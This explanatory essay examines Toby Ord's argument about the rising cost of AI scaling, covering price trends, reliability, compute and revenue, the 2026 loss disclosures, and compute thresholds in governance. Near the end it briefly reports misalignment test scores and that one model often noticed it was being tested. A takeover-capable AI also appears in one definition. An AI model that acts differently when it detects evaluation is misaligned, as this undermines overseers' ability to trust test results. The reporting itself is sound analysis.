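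Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis. In the February 2026 discussion with Tremlett, he described his own result as weak evidence of a noisy trend, rather than the "moderate evidence" of his essay. He was right to ask whether hourly costs are rising, but on the data so far they do not seem to have risen.

The cost of running the latest agent on the hardest task it can manage has still grown exponentially. A horizon that doubles every three months becomes 16 times longer in a year, so if the agent's cost stays at 3% of the human cost, the price of a task at the horizon also rises 16-fold.

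### Record performance and fixed performance

People who say AI is getting more expensive usually mean the cost of the best available performance, while those who say it is getting cheaper mean the cost of a level that some model has already reached. Both can be right. If the price of running a model falls tenfold but the next record takes 100 times as much running, that record costs ten times as much as the last one did.

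Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study that first appeared in November 2025, measured both. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(odds of a right answer) + β₂ × time

where β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a given score. For the main estimate they used only models that offered good value, dropping any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

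| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score (90% interval) | Yearly growth in the odds of a right answer | The same growth at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 13-fold | 9-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 3.0-fold | 2.4-fold |

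The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because chips got cheaper and sellers competed. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone may download and run, where sellers have little room for a markup, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better methods.

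Meanwhile, the cost of matching the record on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress, measured in log odds, was associated with higher spending. This is the best support in this literature for Ord's suspicion that higher spending is driving the scores, but the evidence is mixed. Spending accounted for under a fifth of the progress on the other two benchmarks. Among the seven models that had set records on GPQA, adjusting for price made no difference to the trend, though seven models are too few to prove much either way. The estimated price decline on the software benchmark, which most resembles an agent's work, is so uncertain that prices there may not have fallen at all.

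In his reply for Epoch AI, Denain used the distinction to argue against Ord. Every model on Ord's chart was among the best when it came out, so the chart couldn't show how the price of a given ability changed afterwards. Denain imagined an AI that can build a perfect copy of the web interface for a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. At the lower end of his range, fivefold a year, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

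Developers get these savings partly by training small models on the reasoning of large ones and partly by teaching models to be brief. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 charged more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold, though in just eight months. Denain added that the decline might slow, because models below some size may be too small to be good general agents. He also thought that small models trained on the output of larger ones do better on benchmarks than in practice.

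Epoch AI later published a larger estimate. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. The price fell by 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year. For example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. This may be because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

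These prices can fall for reasons unrelated to technology. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so some of the decline may be subsidy. The prices businesses pay have fallen more slowly than the benchmark figures. Fortune (2026) reported data from the spending platform Ramp showing that American companies paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a drop of 41%. Over the last weeks of that period, frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45%, so part of the saving probably came from choosing weaker models. The price per token is also a poor guide to the price of a finished job if newer models write more.

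For Ord's argument, what matters is how long a new ability stays too expensive to use. That delay is

log(launch price / affordable price) / log(yearly fall in price)

If Ord's highest figure is right, o3 costs $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human. Its cost would fall to the human level in eight months if it dropped fivefold a year, or in five months if it dropped 13-fold. This delay would keep growing, as Ord feared, only if each new record had a higher hourly cost relative to wages than the one before, and METR's data show no sign of that.

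### The price of reliability

Few employers would keep an engineer who failed at half the tasks they took on. Ord had a simple way to estimate how much shorter the tasks must be for an agent to be dependable. In an earlier essay that Ord, in *The Scaling Series*, summarises, he found that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure for every minute that a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the time horizon h as its half-life:

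probability of success = (1/2)^(t / h)

An agent that succeeds on half of tasks as long as its horizon would succeed on 25% of tasks twice that length and 12.5% of tasks three times that length. It would reach 99% only on tasks about 1/70 as long as its horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon, that is about ten minutes. Ord's tentative explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

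When the economist Basil Halperin asked what such high reliability would cost, Ord answered that the price should fall in proportion to the task's length. If a 70-minute task at 50% reliability costs $100, a one-minute task at 99% should cost $1.43. The hourly rate is the same, but the customer gets far less work per request. Joining 70 of these one-minute tasks into one long job brings reliability back down to about 50% (0.99^70 ≈ 0.5), unless someone checks each piece along the way.

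Ord has since accepted that the risk of failure is not constant over a task. He told readers of the Tremlett and Ord thread that Gus Hamilton had shown "pretty convincingly" that failure rates fall as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. This helps with long tasks, since an agent will complete more than 25% of those twice as long as its 50% horizon, h. But if h stays the same and more of the risk comes at the start, the agent reaches a 1% chance of failure sooner, which makes its 99% horizon shorter than h/70. Hamilton found that METR's data hardly constrain how much shorter it is, and his estimate differs from METR's by a factor of 20.

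Unreliable agents are expensive mainly because people have to check their work. If an engineer on $120 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing an hour of an agent's work, the review costs $30, about eight times the $3.60 for the agent. Cheaper tokens would not lower the cost of review, which falls only if the agent's work improves. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described a trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

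### Revenue and compute

Rising costs are sustainable if the work becomes valuable enough to cover them. On METR's scale, with a fixed wage for each human hour, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, so a cost that more than doubles grows faster than the task's value. Ben West raised this point with Ord in the same thread, but thought it an implausible simplification. He asked Ord about two OpenAI graphs, which showed the company's compute and revenue each tripling every year. OpenAI presented this as a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract more customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute.

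Ord was surprised at how closely the graphs matched and a little suspicious, partly because OpenAI didn't make clear which compute it had counted. His main objection was to the idea that compute caused the revenue. If tripling compute triples revenue, revenue varies as compute to the power 1.0, while the corresponding power for test loss is only about 0.05. Revenue would have to respond to small improvements in prediction by exactly the right amount to make up the difference. It would also have to keep doing so while OpenAI moved from pre-training to RL and longer reasoning, competitors cut their prices and fewer potential customers remained. Ord found such a neat exponent implausible for a business, though he could believe in one in physics.

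Ord found it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Another possibility is that OpenAI sets its prices so that revenue keeps pace with what investors have put in. In either case, the match between compute and revenue is no evidence that more compute would have brought in more money. Ord doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have produced ten times the revenue.

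OpenAI's compute and sales would also rise together even if its models never improved, because a company that serves twice as many customers needs about twice the compute to answer them. The compute it uses to serve customers will therefore grow with sales with an exponent close to 1, regardless of scaling laws. Graphs of total compute can't separate this effect from the return on training a better model, which is what Ord's paradox concerns.

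Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was still tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

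## What the argument implies for forecasts and policy

No company can triple its spending on compute every year for long, so Ord's argument implies that AI progress will slow at some point. In February 2026 he told readers that scaling up compute would matter less in future, "maybe half as big a deal" as before. Better methods also contribute to progress, so he did not mean that AI would improve at half the speed. He expected progress to slow a bit in 2026 and appreciably only from 2027, unless someone found a new kind of scaling.

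Ord allowed for this delay because RL still had room to grow. He estimated that companies could increase it about tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and then tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that they could pay for a run of that size. He also thought that METR's time horizons might not show much of the slowdown, because they leave out cost.

Ord's forecast for transformative AI is deliberately much vaguer. *Broad Timelines*, his 2026 essay, loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives such a wide range because well-informed people continue to disagree, and many of them are very unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting powerful AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI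 that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's range is consistent with either a slowdown from 2027 or no slowdown, so only his shorter-term forecast tests his argument about scaling.

### How much of the pace depends on compute

A simple model gives an idea of what a slowdown in compute would do. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

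capability = a + b × log(compute × algorithmic gain)

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow at log 3 / log 12, or 44%, of its old pace. The threefold figure is the Epoch AI estimate that Ord used for o3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, which raises the share to 56%. Ord's "half as big a deal" corresponds roughly to compute doubling each year instead of quadrupling.

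| Growth in compute | Pace left if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Pace left if they improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year, as before | 100% | 100% |
| 2-fold a year | 72% | 78% |
| None | 44% | 56% |

If Ord is right about compute, AI progress would slow by about a quarter, which would be hard to notice in a year or two of noisy benchmark scores. Even if compute stopped growing entirely, progress would continue at about half its current pace.

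This model's weak point is its assumption that the two kinds of growth are independent. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. If a halt in compute growth also cut algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 1.7-fold (half as fast on a logarithmic scale), only 22% of the old overall pace would remain. AI systems that do research themselves would speed up algorithmic progress. If they doubled its logarithmic rate, from threefold to ninefold a year, 88% of the old overall pace would remain without any growth in compute.

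### Better methods and the exponent

On Ord's view that better algorithms change only the constant in a scaling law, a method that makes training k times as efficient turns the 2020 formula into

L = (C₀ / (k × C))^0.05

If the efficiency multiplier k is the same at every scale, halving the loss still takes a million times the compute. But some methods help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Then k grows with compute, roughly as C^0.11, and the exponent relating loss to compute rises from 0.05 to 0.056. Halving the total loss then takes about 260,000 times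 the compute instead of a million times. If the same gain applied to the loss above the floor, the factor would drop from 90 to 57.

The transformer seems to have been an improvement of this kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, and found that the two had different scaling exponents. Most of the other innovations they tested made little difference to the exponent. Ord is therefore right about ordinary improvements, but apparently wrong about the most important one. This fits his own suggestion that a much better way of learning may still be undiscovered.

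Methods that work better at larger scales make the returns to compute better than Ord believes, but they also make progress more dependent on compute. In Davidson's example, which again uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. If the company had tried them at the 2025 scale, the gain might have been only 2.5-fold. In the simple model, this correction lowers the share of the pace of progress that would remain if compute stopped growing from 44% to 37%. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

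### Capability and loss in 2026

By April 2026 progress had sped up on most measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them: METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best fit for these three used a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Epoch AI had earlier dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024.

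The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer and RL works well. Ord would expect this difference, since he thinks RL has improved the skills that benchmarks test more than other skills. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change. Later reasoning models also kept improving at the faster rate, which should not have happened if RL had given only a single boost.

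Until recently, outsiders could not see how much of this came from pre-training. That changed on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to agree on safety limits based on this number. In reply Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his article, sets OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI:

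| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three rows are good evidence for Ord's account of 2024 and 2025. Capability rose 22 points while pre-training hardly improved, so nearly all of the gain came from RL and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 also fits his account, because its loss was less than 4% below GPT-4's 0.91, while the 2020 formula predicts an 11% reduction for its extra compute.

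The last row doesn't fit so well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. From a starting loss of 0.9, those are yearly falls of 2.4% and 17%. Under the 2020 formula, quadrupling compute each year would reduce loss by 7% a year, and a 17% fall would take more than 40 times the effective compute. The comparison is rough because the formula describes general text, whereas OpenAI tested its models on its own code. Still, loss went from falling more slowly than the formula predicts to falling much faster.

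Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measurement, partly because recent models train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked 19 open-weight models on web text, code and other material. Their losses on the three correlated strongly, and the choice of text hardly affected his results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also doubts that the curve is an artefact, although he notes that OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could have hidden some progress then but can't explain the fall in 2026.

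The loss of Anthropic's models began falling faster in the same year on a different test, which makes an artefact less likely. It fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 6% a year. It then fell 10% in seven months, from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

Neither curve can show the return on compute, because both plot loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wrote that he would love to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Anthropic has since supplied part of the missing information. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, and Sam McCandlish, his colleague, added that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵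 FLOP, so these models used less than five times as much compute.

backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes RL. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. By comparison, Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP on Grok 4's post-training alone, with little visible benefit. RL has evidently become far more productive than in the runs he took his slopes from.

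Anthropic apparently reached the frontier without ever larger training runs, which gives some support to Ord's long-standing argument that such runs are a poor way to improve capability. His forecast is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because if most of the progress comes from algorithms, slower growth in training compute should matter less than he expects. His prediction of a little slowing in 2026 also looks wrong, since both companies' losses fell faster than before. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks another such series of advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, the year in which Ord expects the slowdown to show.

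However, Anthropic may still need a lot of compute even though its training runs are small. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. A company might use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and many times that to work out how to train it. In that case, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from research compute, and a halt in spending would hurt progress more than the 44% or 56% suggests.

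### AI systems that do AI research

METR found in November 2026 that models were getting closer to Ord's escalator, the point at which AI systems improve their own methods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. Self-reported productivity gains range from about twofold, in a METR survey, to about fourfold, in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, and both figures come with strong warnings. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes, since an engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments.

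METR has also published a graph of Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, in which the company's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. Readers disagree about the cause. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks the data fit a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, perhaps because Anthropic's staff were using the model. But nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, points out that progress in OpenAI's models also sped up about twofold in 2024, when agents were too weak to help with research. On this view, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale RL about a year after OpenAI did.

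This second explanation fits Ord's argument because it implies that the acceleration is a one-time change at each company. But it doesn't explain why the losses, which developers measure before RL begins, fell faster at both companies in 2026. Reasoning models may have helped indirectly by writing better training text, or AI may have sped up research on pre-training itself. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

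Whether the escalator would keep speeding up depends on a ratio that Davidson calls r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the research effort. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, even with a fixed stock of chips, and peters out if r is below 1. Methods that work best at large scale inflate the usual estimates of r, because companies increased their compute while using them. Davidson asks the companies to publish how well their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would show how large the error is.

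### Inference after training and inside it

Most of Ord's work on policy concerns inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), he argued that the consequences for AI governance depend on where developers use inference compute. They can use it at deployment, to give longer answers to customers' questions, or during training, when a model reasons at length to produce material from which its successor learns.

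A powerful model would have less immediate impact if it needed heavy inference at deployment. If each copy needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give officials and safety researchers some time to study them. A thief who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) would still have to pay to run it, and open-weight models would be less useful and less dangerous. Access would also become less equal, because people who pay more would get better answers.

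The effects of high running costs fade as prices fall. Epoch AI has estimated that prices fall between 5- and 13-fold a year, and at those rates a 100-fold increase in running costs disappears in about two to three years. The effects are useful while they last, but a government could not rely on them for long.

In an October 2025 report for the research organisation GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord qualified several of these claims. He now wrote that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the importance of stolen and open weights. He also added a danger that the February version had omitted. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few very good answers, so they can spend heavily on inference for each one. This makes more models capable enough to be dangerous, including those that anyone can download.

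Ord also softened his view of compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and laws in California and New York use 10²⁶. Ord's rule of thumb in February was that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8, well above both thresholds. He concluded that inference scaling could break the approach. By October he wrote that it would "complicate" the approach, and he noted that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Counting inference towards the threshold would not solve the problem, because the law would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

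Training more efficiently is a simpler way to stay under the threshold, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's warning that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, though it expects the change to affect it more than most developers. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about two years, and at sixfold a year in about 15 months. Lowering the threshold once therefore helps only for that long. International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would face the same problem, as backslashN observes, because smaller clusters eventually suffice.

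Inference during training raises a different problem. It might let capability rise quickly inside a company before anyone outside hears of it, since the EU's threshold, as Ord describes it, requires oversight only once a company deploys the model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017. The program ran its neural network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made it play better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search, and repeated the process. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Even without any search, the final network played at about the level of a human professional. Ord doesn't know whether language models could improve the same way.

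Part of this has already happened, whatever method the companies used. By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had an unreleased model with a clearly lower loss than any they had put on sale, and the public knows about these models because the companies chose to disclose them. Both have promised to let independent evaluators test such models from inside the company.

Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would catch gains from more efficient training, which a compute threshold misses, but not gains from RL or longer reasoning. A cap set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. Ivanov estimated that capability rose by 6.9 points a year among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress.

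Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that developers would turn to heavier RL on smaller models. He thinks this is riskier because intense training magnifies any mistake in the rewards. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested.
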